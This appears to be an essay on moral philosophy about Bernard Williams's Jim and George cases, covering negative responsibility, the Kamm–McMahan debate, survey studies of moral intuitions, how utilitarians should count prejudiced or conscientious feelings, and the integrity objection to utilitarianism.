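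Natural disasters are harder for Williams. If twenty people are trapped in a cave with the water rising, no one's projects threaten them, so nobody like Pedro is responsible for their deaths. It seems to follow that Jim is more responsible for the deaths if he leaves them to the flood than if he leaves them to Pedro. McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, relies on the opposite assumption. He imagines that Jim knows everything about his situation except where the threat comes from. All twenty prisoners will die unless he kills one, which will save the rest. McMahan thinks Jim may kill one if the threat is natural. Some people think it more important to prevent harm from wrongdoing than equal harm from natural causes, but nobody, he says, thinks it *less* important. He concludes that Jim may also kill one if the threat comes from a captain.

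This is a good argument for shooting, and Williams could accept it, because he probably agreed with the conclusion. It also shows that the distinction between Jim's projects and someone else's does not settle how strong a reason Jim has to save the prisoners, who need saving just as badly from Pedro as from a flood. The distinction is more plausible as a claim about how we should describe Jim's refusal. If he failed to save them from a flood, we would say that he let twenty people drown, but if Pedro shot them, we would have to mention Pedro. The relatives would presumably be much angrier with Pedro and the captain than with Jim.

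### Is negative responsibility really the problem?

Philosophers soon defended the doctrine of negative responsibility, which Williams was attacking and which holds that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we bring about. John Harris (1974) replied within a year in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity*, and by 1983 the case was familiar enough for Martin Hollis to call a paper "Jim and the Indians". According to an online commentary, *Preliminary objection to Williams*, both Harris and Nancy Davis (1980) argued that there is nothing wrong with negative responsibility itself. The commentary adds that it seems a natural way to think about ethics, since we naturally try to stop people we come across doing evil.

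We are responsible for some of the things we fail to prevent. Suppose the captain is superstitious and will call off the execution if anyone sneezes. If Jim knows this and does not bother to sneeze, he has done something dreadful, and it would be no defence to say that Pedro's actions are Pedro's affair. Williams would have agreed, since he did not think Jim could dismiss the prisoners as none of his business. But the utilitarian needs the further claim that we are responsible for what we fail to prevent *to the same degree and in the same way* as for what we do.

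The difference matters most when the only way to prevent something terrible is to do something terrible. If Jim is as responsible for Pedro's twenty killings as he would be for his own, he can subtract one from twenty and conclude that he should shoot. If he is less responsible for them, or responsible in a different way, he may still decide to shoot, but he can't justify it by subtraction alone. People who think we ought to stop evildoers can agree about the sneeze and still disagree about how responsible Jim is for Pedro's killings.

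*Preliminary objection to Williams* suggests a different defence of him, on which he objected to the impartial viewpoint from which utilitarians ask us to take on negative responsibility, rather than to negative responsibility as such. Jim has to look at the square as if from nowhere in particular, so his own point of view loses its special importance in his thinking. This defence fits a good deal of what Williams wrote, but it concedes slightly too much to Harris and Davis. Williams did say that he was criticising the notion of negative responsibility, and that he wanted to start from the effect of Pedro's projects on Jim.

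Blomberg's more recent account in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* gives Williams some support. Blomberg argues that someone can be fully blameworthy for another person's free action by intentionally creating the conditions for it in a way that causes it. The captain does this to Pedro by ordering the execution. The Jim who wants to inherit the land arguably does it too, since he refuses the offer so that Pedro will shoot. But the original Jim doesn't create the conditions for the shooting, because he finds the prisoners already against the wall, and refusing would leave things as they were before the captain spoke to him. This does not prove that he would be blameless if he refused, since there may be other ways of becoming responsible for another person's act. It does suggest that his position would be very different from the captain's, although the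 same twenty deaths depend on both of them.

*Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility* treats responsibility as the basis of Williams's whole objection. It argues that any moral theory must respect a "Responsibility Constraint", under which an act counts as right or wrong only if agents could reasonably be held responsible for it. A consequentialist can respond by adopting a robust account of what people are responsible for and accepting the surprising verdicts that follow. The paper's example is coercion. She might say, for instance, that Jim does nothing wrong by refusing, despite the worse outcome, because Pedro would be responsible for the killing. This verdict is more lenient towards Jim than Williams's own view that he probably ought to shoot. Given that view, Williams can hardly have thought that the twenty deaths were too far outside Jim's responsibility to bear on what he should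 do.

### Killing at the captain's invitation

So far the captain's plan has mattered mostly for the case where Jim refuses. Frances Kamm, in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), thought it also matters if he accepts, because responsibility for the killing may then pass from Jim to the captain. McMahan sets out her argument in detail before rejecting it.

Kamm grants that several things help to make it permissible for Jim to shoot. The offer is in every prisoner's interest before anyone knows who will die, and the man Jim shoots will be no worse off and would have agreed. But she focuses on a further fact, that the idea comes from the captain. To isolate it, she compares two versions of the story in which the prisoners have no chance to consent. In Scan, Jim watches from a distance with an infallible telekinetic brain scanner and learns that the captain will release nineteen prisoners if someone else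 kills one first. In Offer, the captain makes Jim the offer himself. Kamm thinks that Jim keeps some of the responsibility if he kills in Scan, but that the captain bears all of it if Jim kills in Offer, so that only the captain is to blame and liable to punishment or to pay compensation. She concludes that this makes the killing "more permissible", and that collaborating with evil can sometimes be morally better than acting on one's own.

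Kamm's other example is a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant on behalf of a landlord. She thinks the lawyer can act permissibly, and without being responsible for the harm, even though it would be wrong for the landlord to evict the tenant himself. Jim acts as the captain's agent, just as the lawyer acts as the landlord's.

McMahan's first complaint is that Kamm gives no rule for when responsibility passes from one person to the other. There are many cases between Scan and Offer. The captain might make the offer only because he overhears Jim muttering about whether to shoot. Or he might say within Jim's hearing that he would free the other prisoners if someone shot one of them, much as Henry II is supposed to have wondered aloud who would rid him of Thomas Becket. In both cases Jim and the captain each help to start things, and it is hard to believe that all the blame shifts from one to the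 other at a precise point between Scan and Offer.

The view also implies that the captain could change his share of the blame by choosing when to speak. Suppose he knows that Jim has scanned his brain and is about to volunteer. If the captain speaks first, he takes all the blame, but if he waits a moment, he may be able to share it with Jim. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the captain could have this power.

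McMahan then imagines that Jim has a cheaper scanner. It shows that the captain is certain to release nineteen prisoners if Jim kills one now, and very likely to offer him the same terms if he goes over to talk. It also shows that the captain is getting irritable and that his terms will probably get worse. Jim would have to go over unarmed, and he might then have to kill two prisoners to save eighteen. On Kamm's view, Jim has some reason to take this risk, because an offer would free him from responsibility, and he ought to take the risk if an offer is likely enough. McMahan thinks Jim has no reason to take it, because he would do the same thing for the same purpose with or without an offer, and he should not gamble with a prisoner's life to improve his own moral position.

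This last argument seems decisive, and it is especially awkward for anyone who uses Kamm's view to defend Jim's integrity. Someone who could already save nineteen people but walks across the square to get an offer first is worrying about keeping his hands clean, just as critics suspected Williams of recommending. McMahan also points to troubling cases of similar reasoning. Some participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were seriously harming someone, overcame their reluctance when the experimenter said he would be responsible. Military commanders sometimes decide that they may attack a civilian area because those who first fired weapons from it will be to blame for the deaths. McMahan suspects an element of bad faith in such reasoning.

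He deals with the lawyer differently. The landlord's right to evict the tenant means only that other people may not stop him. It does not make the eviction permissible, so he has no permission to pass on to his lawyer. If we don't blame the lawyer, it is because his professional role excuses him, though he may still have acted wrongly. Jim's case is different because his reason for acting is that nineteen people will live, while the lawyer's only reason to evict the tenant is his duty to his client.

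McMahan thinks Jim should shoot in Scan. If Jim is a foreign spy who cannot reveal himself, and so cannot get an offer, McMahan thinks he is required to kill one prisoner and nobody should blame him. He thinks the dead man's relatives deserve compensation from the captain, not from Jim. McMahan agrees with Kamm that all the blame belongs to the captain in Offer, but he thinks this is also true in Scan, because the captain created the situation and Jim responded to it as well as anyone could.

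Blomberg says that someone who brings about another person's act may be *fully* blameworthy for it without being *solely* blameworthy. The captain can therefore be fully to blame for the prisoner's death whatever Jim does, without this reducing any blame Jim bears. Whether Jim is also to blame depends on whether he had a good enough reason to shoot.

Williams could not comfortably rely on Kamm's view. He complained that utilitarians treat Jim as a point at which other people's projects produce results. If Jim shoots a man and then says that the killing was the captain's, he treats himself in much the same way. Jim would be closer to Williams's idea of integrity if he said that he killed the man himself, to save the others.

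### The prisoners' begging

The utilitarian case for accepting the offer does not depend on the fact that the prisoners are begging Jim to accept. A utilitarian would count the begging as evidence that they value survival, but would think one death better than twenty even if all the prisoners were unconscious. For most people the begging probably makes a large difference. It means that the people who would have the most obvious complaint against Jim for shooting one of them are asking him to do it.

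The prisoners' begging is not quite the same as consent, however. They beg before they know which of them Jim will shoot, and it is reasonable for each of them to do so, because if Jim draws lots, each prisoner's chance of surviving rises from zero to nineteen in twenty. But some of the men are defiant. Suppose the captain hands Jim a gun and points to one who says he would rather they all died than entertain the captain. The other nineteen cannot consent on his behalf. He will die either way, though, and many people would think this enough to justify shooting him. They would probably still find it much harder than shooting a man who had agreed to the lottery.

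One can remove both features by changing the victim. Suppose the captain will free all twenty prisoners if Jim shoots a villager who is watching from the edge of the square. As before, one person dies if Jim accepts and twenty die if he refuses. But the villager has not agreed to anything, and he would otherwise have lived. Some people who would shoot a prisoner would surely not shoot him. A utilitarian will treat the two offers alike, except that Jim now has to trust the captain a little. If Jim shoots the villager and the captain breaks his word, twenty-one people will die. If q is the probability that the captain keeps his word, the expected number of deaths from accepting is 21 − 20q, so accepting is better only when q is above one in twenty.

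This supports Williams's claim that one cannot find the answer to Jim's case by asking only the utilitarian's questions. If it is right for Jim to shoot a prisoner, that seems to be largely because the prisoner would die anyway and wants Jim to accept. The utilitarian reaches the same verdict without relying on either fact. She can reply that the villager's life is worth no more than a prisoner's, and that our reluctance to shoot the villager is a prejudice in favour of people who are not yet in danger. That position is consistent but now controversial, and she can no longer say that the answer in Jim's case is too obvious for any other way of thinking about it to be worth considering.

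Williams left the case unfinished. He thought that anyone who discussed it further should begin by taking seriously the difference between my killing someone and someone else killing them because of what I do. They should then ask why this difference seems to have less force, or a different kind of force, for Jim than for George. He suggested two lines of inquiry but pursued neither.

One question is how far a strong objection to killing people just *is* an objection to their being killed. If Jim objects to killing only because of what it does to the victims, his objection gives him a reason to accept, since more of them will die if he refuses, and they are telling him so. If he also objects to being a killer, he will still feel some resistance, whatever they say. George's opposition to chemical weapons may include more of this objection to doing the thing himself. It is also easier for him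 to act on, because nobody is in front of him begging him to take the job.

Williams also suggested asking how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present, rather than hypothetical, future or elsewhere. Jim can see the prisoners, while the people George's decision might affect are possible victims of a war that may never happen. A utilitarian would normally say that being nearby matters morally only because it can make one more certain of helping. Williams was less sure, and he warned against underestimating the significance of immediacy.

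Williams even doubted that Jim should try to reason his way to a full answer. There is probably no time, and it "might not even be decent" to think systematically about the value of human life while standing in front of twenty terrified people. Jim may simply act in response to the prisoners' presence. Williams suspected that acting this way is very often an extremely good thing. That is not very reassuring here, though, because one can just as easily imagine the sight of a terrified man making Jim drop the gun. If the utilitarian is right about what Jim should do, it is partly luck whether the immediacy of the situation leads him to do it.

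### Surveys about Jim

Several psychologists and philosophers have surveyed people about cases like this one. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, gave Jim's case to 40 undergraduates at Rutgers University and 62 professional philosophers at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Half of the versions were about "Jim", and the others put the reader in his place, with the captain making "you" the offer. The first question was whether Jim is, or you are, morally obligated to shoot and kill one prisoner to save the others.

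Among the undergraduates, 19% said that they themselves would be obligated to shoot, and 53% said that Jim would be. The pattern was reversed among the philosophers. Of those who read about themselves, 36% said they would be obligated, compared with 9% of those who read about Jim.

Tobia and colleagues also asked 49 philosophers about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a bystander switches it onto a side track, where it will kill one. This time they asked whether switching it was permissible. They compared the answers with those that Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, had collected from undergraduates, and found the same pattern as before.

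| Who answered, and the question | Yes, about "you" | Yes, about the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates: is shooting one prisoner obligatory? | 19% | 53% |
| Philosophers: is shooting one prisoner obligatory? | 36% | 9% |
| Undergraduates: is switching the trolley permissible? | 65% | 90% |
| Philosophers: is switching the trolley permissible? | 89% | 64% |

Tobia and colleagues asked whether philosophers are experts in moral judgement. Philosophers often use intuitive verdicts as evidence against a theory. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's transplant case, for example, a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Many people feel this would be wrong, which counts against some forms of utilitarianism. When experiments show that irrelevant details can sway such feelings, philosophers sometimes reply that the participants were not experts. But if it makes no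 moral difference whether the story is about you or about Jim, the philosophers in this study were also swayed by an irrelevant detail, though in the other direction.

One reason to be careful with these figures is that the groups were small. The undergraduate percentages were 4 students out of 21 and 10 out of 19, and if one fewer student had said yes about Jim, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Tobia and colleagues also point out that their philosophers worked in all areas of the subject, so specialists in ethics might have done better.

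Later attempts to find the same effect have mostly failed. Florian Cova and colleagues repeated many experiments in philosophy in 2018 and could not reproduce Nadelhoffer and Feltz's result. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a larger, preregistered online study of laypeople and expert moral philosophers. It tested five kinds of bias, each with its own story. Only the story called Perspective, which tested the difference between judging oneself and judging someone else, showed no effect in either group even by a lenient standard. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that the effect probably does not exist, and mention another failed replication. Their summary doesn't identify the story used for Perspective, so the result is evidence against the effect in general but not necessarily a repeat of Jim's case.

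The evidence is mixed. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi found that people's judgements about what someone ought to do varied with whether they were judging themselves or another person, but their experiment was about people who cannot do what they ought to do, which is not Jim's problem. Overall, it would be unwise to conclude much from the difference between 19% and 53%, or between 36% and 9%.

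Other ways of wording the question may matter more. In a story by Horvath and Wiegmann, Carl can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to say that he should do it when the question ended by mentioning that the swimmers would be saved than when it ended by mentioning that the fisherman would be killed. The philosophers showed no significant difference. When another philosopher asked how secure this contrast was, Alex Wiegmann allowed that one might be sceptical about it, but he thought the effect on laypeople was real and said he would bet on a successful replication. A similar change of wording in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's well-known problem about a disease affected both philosophers and laypeople.

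Even if the figures for Jim were completely reliable, they would be weak evidence about whether Williams was right. Someone who says that Jim is not *obligated* to shoot may think that shooting would be wrong, permissible, or even admirable but too much to demand. Williams's own view is hard to place on this questionnaire, because he thought that the utilitarian was probably right about what Jim should do, and someone who agreed with him could still hesitate over the word "obligated".

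"You" and "Jim" may also not be in the same position. Tobia and colleagues assume that they are, since it would be arbitrary for an act to be obligatory for one person and not for another when everything else is equal. Williams could agree with that but deny that everything else is equal. He tells us almost nothing about what Jim cares about, while a reader who imagines being in the square brings her own convictions with her. A lifelong pacifist might think that she could not shoot but that a botanist with no particular views on the matter should. Tobia and colleagues considered explanations like this and replied that anyone who offers one needs evidence that people really see a relevant difference and that they are right about it. The pacifist example also doesn't easily account for the philosophers' answers, since they were more likely to say that they themselves should shoot than that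 Jim should.

A better test would vary the features that Williams and his critics disagree about. Researchers could ask the same people about a prisoner who begs, a prisoner who objects, and a villager who is not in danger, and then ask how obvious each answer seemed and what they had considered. If most people gave the same answer each time and mentioned only the number of deaths, Williams would have been wrong about how people ordinarily think. Whatever the results, he could still say that people *ought* to consider more than the number of deaths, and a utilitarian could still disagree.

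## The resented minority: can the agent's distress be counted?

The invented sum for George counted his distress at doing work he opposes as 1 unit, which was too little to change the answer. A utilitarian who wanted George to turn down the job, or Jim to turn down the captain, could make this figure much larger. Jim might have nightmares for the rest of his life, and George might become so miserable that he is no use to his wife and children. Utilitarians often handle hard cases by counting the agent's guilt or misery among the consequences. Williams thought that a consistent utilitarian could not do so.

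He also considered the precedent the agent sets, which utilitarians often mention. People tend to think they may do what others have done, and in his half of Smart and Williams he credited Edmund Burke with seeing how important this can be. But a precedent counts against an otherwise good act only if the people who follow it are confused. Suppose a doctor rightly skips a safety check in an emergency, and her juniors then start skipping it on ordinary days. The precedent does harm because they overlook how their situation differs from hers. If it were the same, skipping the check would be the best thing for them to do too.

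Williams thought utilitarians should count the harm of setting a bad example, as long as they are realistic about who will follow it. That depends on how public the act is and on the agent's standing, both of which mattered greatly to Sir Thomas More. George is an obscure chemist, and hardly anyone will ever be in a position to copy Jim.

### Feelings that rest on a mistake

Suppose George takes the job and then feels dreadful because he thinks he has done wrong. If we leave out his feelings, accepting scores −6 + 2 = −4 and refusing scores −10, so by utilitarian standards he was right to accept and his guilt rests on a false belief. A thoroughly rational utilitarian in his place would not feel guilty, so there would be no distress to count.

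George may still feel guilty. Williams first made the modest point that a utilitarian will see no use in such guilt and should not encourage it by giving it much weight. Even at full weight, one man's feelings hardly matter next to the nineteen lives in Jim's case, though in George's case the distress is closer in size and kind to the other things at stake. Williams then argued for the stronger conclusion that the utilitarian should give these feelings no weight at all.

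This is surprising, because classical utilitarians claim to take people as they are and to count every form of happiness and unhappiness. A utilitarian dentist would not ignore a patient's terror just because the drill was harmless. Williams used a third example to show that utilitarians cannot consistently treat George's guilt in the same way.

### A harmless minority

A racial minority does the other citizens of its society no particular harm and no great good. The others are so prejudiced that they find the sight of these people, and even the knowledge that they are there, very disagreeable. Somebody proposes removing the minority in some way. Programmes to change the majority's feelings would probably be slow and ineffective.

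Williams gave no figures, but suppose there are 20 people in the minority and 1,000 other citizens. Removal would reduce the well-being of each member of the minority by 60 units, or 1,200 in all. Discomfort at their presence reduces the well-being of each of the others by 2 units, or 2,000 in all. Removing them would therefore increase total well-being by 800 units, and the gain would be larger if the majority were larger or more prejudiced.

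The utilitarian could look for further effects of removal, such as fear among other minorities that they will be next. But Williams asked whether the majority's unpleasant feelings should count simply as unpleasant feelings. The utilitarian has a reason to say no, because these feelings are irrational by his own standards. He would try to discount them in himself, so it seems unreasonable for him to give them full weight in others. He might therefore exclude pains that people have only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Removal would then score −1,200, so he would let the minority stay.

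But George and Jim also feel bad because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. If the utilitarian protects the minority by discounting distress that comes from such views, he can no longer appeal to George's misery or Jim's nightmares.

### From prejudice to conscience

Léger (1980), in *A critique of Bernard Williams' recent challenge to utilitarianism*, objected that Williams begs the question about how irrational feelings should count in the sum. The objection has some force, because Williams calls a feeling irrational if the act was best before anyone counted the feeling, but a utilitarian judges acts by all their effects. If George's distress exceeded 6 units, accepting would be wrong, as George feels it is. Likewise, if we count the majority's discomfort, the minority's presence does make things worse. Whether the feelings are mistaken seems to depend on whether we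 have already decided to count them.

D. P. Dryer raised a similar difficulty for Smart in a 1975 article on the book, quoted in Edward's *Bernard Williams secondary literature summaries* (2026). Smart wants to show that an attitude is ill-founded if it leads to less satisfaction overall. Dryer argued that, to show this, Smart has to discount the satisfactions and dissatisfactions that the attitude itself produces. Smart therefore needs some other ground for calling the attitude ill-founded, and if he appeals to one, he is no longer a utilitarian.

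Williams could reply that George would be miserable in the job because he thinks it is wrong, not the other way round. By utilitarian standards, even if his misery did make the job wrong, he would be right only by accident, and his belief that it is wrong regardless of his misery would still be a mistake.

This is a good defence of calling the misery irrational, but not of giving it no weight. A devout family might grieve because an undertaker left out part of a funeral rite that they think matters in itself. A utilitarian will think they are wrong about that, but it would be strange for him to ignore their grief. If he did, he would presumably also have to ignore their pleasure when a rite went well. Marshall points out that utilitarians who dismissed all commitments as irrational would be left counting only egoistic satisfactions.

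The utilitarian needs a narrower principle that excludes racial prejudice without excluding everything else utilitarians disagree with. The economist John Harsanyi offered one in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He measured social utility by people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. This excludes any dislike of the minority that rests only on false rumours. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are a person's true preferences. He thought that utilitarian obligations rest on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice.

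Harsanyi's principle lets a utilitarian ignore the majority's wish to be rid of the minority, because that wish is hostile, and still count George's opposition to the job, because George bears nobody any ill will. Williams's argument from prejudice to conscience therefore works only against someone who excludes the prejudice because it is irrational by utilitarian standards. Hostility seems a much better reason for excluding it.

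However, the majority might feel an aversion to the minority without being hostile. They could wish its members well but want them to live somewhere else. Harsanyi would have to decide whether this preference was antisocial, and he had no general test. He mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but regretted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for telling them apart.

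One could avoid judging people's motives by ignoring all preferences about other people. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) finds that a rule using only self-regarding preferences violates the strong Pareto principle, which says that society should prefer one option to another if everyone thinks it at least as good and someone thinks it better. Suppose Ann can have 5 units of comfort and Ben 1, or they can have 2 each. Ann cares so much about Ben that they both prefer 2 each, but adding up their comfort favours the first option by 6 to 4. Such a rule would also exclude George's concern for the victims of chemical weapons, along with the prejudice.

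Excluding a preference is different from excluding a feeling. Even if nobody ought to satisfy the majority's wish, its members will still feel uncomfortable. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a reply to Harsanyi, argues that his reasoning should lead him to count happiness instead of preferences. If we count one person's pure concern for the welfare of others, we count those others more than once. In George's case, the possible victims are already in the sum, so only his distress would be a new item. But on this view the majority's discomfort seems to be a new item too.

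### Counting everything

Harsanyi named Smart as someone who disagreed with him about antisocial preferences. In his half of Smart and Williams, Smart imagines a universe whose only sentient being is delighted by the false belief that others exist and are in torment. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant is grieved by the same belief, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. He admits that the example is repugnant, but compares this reaction to the distaste we would have for cheese if we had received an electric shock whenever we tasted it as children. He thinks pleasures are bad only because of the harm they cause, and that we come to dislike sadists' pleasure in itself because sadists in our world invariably do harm.

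Someone who thinks this should presumably count the majority's discomfort as well, and try to protect the minority by changing how people feel. Suppose an education programme costs 300 units. The table compares each policy with doing nothing, for different weights given to the discomfort.

| Policy | Full weight | Half weight | No weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the minority | +800 | −200 | −1,200 |
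| Education that ends three quarters of the discomfort | +1,200 | +450 | −300 |
| Education that ends one quarter of it | +200 | −50 | −300 |

Education is better than removal if it works well, even when the discomfort gets full weight, but removal is better if education works badly, as Williams stipulated. A utilitarian could fairly say that expelling people usually has terrible effects that these figures leave out, but then the minority would be safe only because of those effects.

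A possible compromise is to give half weight to distress based on incorrect information. Harsanyi suggested in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) that people's own informed preferences would presumably give less weight to pleasures and displeasures of this kind. Half weight protects the minority from 1,000 prejudiced citizens, but if there were 10,000, removing the minority would score +8,800. It also gives no reason to discount George's distress, since he is not misinformed about the laboratory.

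Edward asks why Smart can't count Jim's disgust with himself and say that nineteen lives outweigh it. Smart can, and the example of the minority doesn't show that this is inconsistent. But the disgust then doesn't change what Jim should do, so counting it doesn't help a utilitarian who hoped to avoid telling him to shoot.

### The charge of squeamishness

If nineteen lives easily outweigh Jim's disgust, he may seem self-indulgently squeamish for refusing to shoot. Williams thought this charge was powerful and that non-utilitarians could make it too, but he did not think it gave Jim a new reason to shoot.

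If Jim is already a utilitarian, he will regard his feelings as unpleasant experiences that hardly matter beside nineteen lives, and no one needs to tell him so. If he is not, his revulsion expresses the thought that it would be wrong to shoot this man. Accepting the charge would mean treating the revulsion as merely an unpleasant experience, which will not help him find out whether the thought is true. Similarly, if a juror has a nagging doubt about whether the defendant is guilty, telling him that a retrial would cost far more than his discomfort is worth does not answer the doubt. The charge can lead Jim to ask himself how seriously he believes that shooting is wrong, and why, but it cannot settle whether it is wrong.

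As Williams noted, this is especially awkward for Smart, who believed that moral principles express attitudes. If they do, Jim's revulsion is part of his moral views, not just a side effect of them.

Williams thought the charge unsettles people because they are at least partly not utilitarians. They experience right and wrong partly through such feelings and through a sense of what they could live with. If they regarded those feelings as events outside their moral selves, he thought, they would literally lose their integrity. He went on to argue that utilitarianism also alienates people from their actions.

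In his 1976 essay, Williams added that morally self-indulgent people take pleasure in the thought of having expressed their generosity, rather than in how things will turn out. Someone who asks what a generous person would do, and then does it, has an odd way of thinking but is not self-indulgent, because he isn't admiring himself. Williams also thought the charge less plausible when the agent sacrifices a lot. This helps George more than Jim, because George stays poor if he refuses, though so does his family, while Jim's refusal leads to other people's deaths.

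Utilitarians often reply that people can learn to disregard misplaced guilt, as a lapsed Catholic can learn to disregard guilt about missing Mass. Williams thought this a poor comparison because the lapsed Catholic wants to be rid of the Mass and its claims, whereas Jim stands by his horror of killing, and the utilitarian generally wants him to keep it.

One can, however, stand by a feeling in general and still sometimes override it. People are right to fear heights, but someone on a glass floor at the top of a tower can sensibly ignore the fear. There, a separate fact, the strength of the glass, shows that the fear is misplaced. Nothing similar shows that Jim's horror is misplaced, unless he already accepts that only outcomes matter. Williams allowed that experience can teach people when to make exceptions to rules about promises and truth-telling. But he saw no reason to think that most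 of the dispositions we value could survive if they gave way whenever a utilitarian calculation required it.

Dryer thought that Williams had refuted only Smart's version of utilitarianism. According to Edward, Dryer took Smart to hold both that an act is best only if it produces the most happiness and that people should consider nothing else whenever they deliberate. Dryer thought that Williams's argument threatened only the second claim. Jeremy Bentham had used utility chiefly to assess a society's laws and morals, and a utilitarian of this kind could bring people up to be horrified by killing without ever asking Jim to weigh his horror as a form of unhappiness. This answers the argument about squeamishness well, but it helps less with the resented minority, because Bentham's legislator has to decide questions such as whether to remove them.

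Williams also asked what such a utilitarian could mean by saying that a person with a good disposition had acted wrongly. Suppose George refuses the job, as anyone with his convictions would, and the utilitarian is glad that people have such convictions. She can't mean that he would have accepted if he had deliberated better, because he deliberated as people like him do. Nor can she mean that we should bring people up not to make this mistake. She has to say that she wants there to be people who sometimes give the wrong answer when they ask themselves what is right. That is not absurd, since one can also want judges who apply the law even when the result is bad. But if George asks her whether to take the job, she has to choose between telling him what would be best and encouraging him to remain the kind of person she wants him to be.

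## The committed person asked to step aside

A utilitarian who tells George to take the job is asking him to act against one of his convictions because of how zealous another chemist happens to be. Williams thought there was something absurd about such requests. To show this, in his half of Smart and Williams, he described a man in a more extreme position than George or Jim. The man has built his life around a project, and the utilitarian expects him to step aside from it when other people's projects change the utilitarian sum.

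Williams didn't say what the man's project was. Suppose the man has spent thirty years compiling the only full dictionary of his grandparents' language and is also trying to be a good utilitarian.

### Why the utilitarian needs other projects

As a utilitarian, the lexicographer has the general project of bringing about the best outcomes he can. Williams called this a higher-order project because it is largely about the success of other, lower-order projects, such as feeding a family, learning the cello or finishing a dictionary.

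The claim that utilitarians would have nothing to promote without lower-order projects is slightly too strong. People also enjoy things they never aimed at, such as a warm evening, and a utilitarian could still try to provide more of those. Williams allowed for this by saying that good outcomes consist *in part* of people's carrying out their projects.

The pursuit of happiness could not be everyone's only lower-order project either. Williams doubted that anyone who pursued only happiness could succeed, a point he called an ancient platitude. To be happy, one has to be involved in something else, or at least content with it. He accepted that some people devote themselves to pleasure, but he noticed that among the very rich this often has a ritual quality, apparently meant to keep boredom away. The lexicographer wants to finish the dictionary. If he is happy, it is because the work absorbs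 him, and he would be less happy if he did it only to cheer himself up.

Some projects are commitments, and a utilitarian who studied people might find that those with commitments are happier than those without. Williams meant "happier" in a sense no utilitarian could object to, for instance that they are less likely to have a breakdown or kill themselves. He thought Smart had used the word less strictly. Smart discussed a man who gets pleasure from electrodes in his brain, and suggested that we call a satisfaction "happiness" only if we approve of it. Williams asked where a utilitarian could get this extra approval, other than from further satisfaction.

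Nothing so far counts against utilitarianism. A utilitarian can be glad that the lexicographer has his dictionary and hope that other people find something similar.

### One lot among others

The difficulty begins when the lexicographer asks what he himself should do. As a utilitarian, he must consider every satisfaction he could help bring about, for anybody, and his own projects count only as "one lot among others". Suppose finishing the dictionary would bring him 30 units of well-being and its few readers 10. He also writes very good pub quizzes. Doing them properly would take up all his time, and each person who enjoys them gains 0.1 units.

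| What other people want | Dictionary | Best alternative | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people want his quizzes | 40 | 20 | Finish the dictionary |
| 500 people want his quizzes | 40 | 50 | Write quizzes |
| 200 people want his quizzes, and a vandal will do 60 units of damage to the library unless he guards it | 40 | 60 | Guard the library |

The dictionary is equally valuable in all three rows, and he is equally devoted to it; only other people's wants differ. In the second row he has to help with a harmless project, and in the third he has to frustrate a harmful one. Williams thought that a utilitarian's decisions depend on other people's projects in both ways, and that there is no fixed limit to how much they can depend on them.

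The utilitarian can answer that the lexicographer's satisfaction was already included in the sum and was too small. Williams thought this answer perfectly reasonable for many projects. If the man only liked doing the crossword, he could hardly complain when something more useful came up. But Williams thought the answer was inadequate for commitments, and that there might be no adequate one. Raising the figure above 30 units would not help because, as with George's commitment, it would only change the point at which the man should give way.

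Williams objected to how the man has to see his own work to accept the answer. Until now he has worked on the dictionary because the language is dying and hardly anyone else knows it well enough. He now has to see the dictionary as a source of satisfaction, partly his own, and drop it when a larger source appears elsewhere. Williams said that this makes him a "channel" between everyone's projects, including his own, and the decision with the best results. This view leaves out that his decisions come from the things he takes most seriously. Williams called the demand an attack on the man's integrity "in the most literal sense", because it separates him from his actions and the convictions behind them.

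Being a channel is not always bad. A returning officer at an election counts the votes, including her own, and declares the candidate with the most votes the winner. Nobody thinks she has betrayed the candidate she voted for. But she does this for one night and can go back to campaigning in the morning, whereas the lexicographer is always in this role. Even when he is working on the dictionary, he may do so only because the latest count favoured it.

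Williams did not think the man should maximise the success of his own projects instead. He wrote that we are not "primarily janitors of any system of values, even our own". Someone who kept checking which of his commitments most needed attention would have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Williams thought that when a deep reaction conflicts with the best outcome, we should start by trying to understand the reaction, rather than discount it or simply add it to the sum.

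Williams also mistrusted the humility that some people might admire in the lexicographer for stepping aside. He thought Christians had treated humility, understood as more than a correct view of oneself, as a virtue because it involved subservience to God. In a secular setting, he thought, it could only be subservience to other people and their projects.

A person like this is also easy to exploit. Anyone who wanted to stop the dictionary could threaten the library. Williams made a similar point about conflicts between a utilitarian and an uncooperative opponent. The utilitarian must always take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can escalate, and the utilitarian then has to escalate in turn, although both can see that it will end badly. Williams thought people need a firm disposition to hold back, even when holding back has bad results. A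 utilitarian can welcome this disposition for its effects, but she is then recommending that people not think like utilitarians when they are provoked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry goes further, arguing that if all agents gave up every deep project except maximising utility, there would no longer be separate agents, only a single super-agent, rather like a swarm of bees. This seems exaggerated. A utilitarian society would still want lexicographers and nurses, and most of them could spend most days doing what they cared about, as long as they were ready to stop when maximising utility required it.

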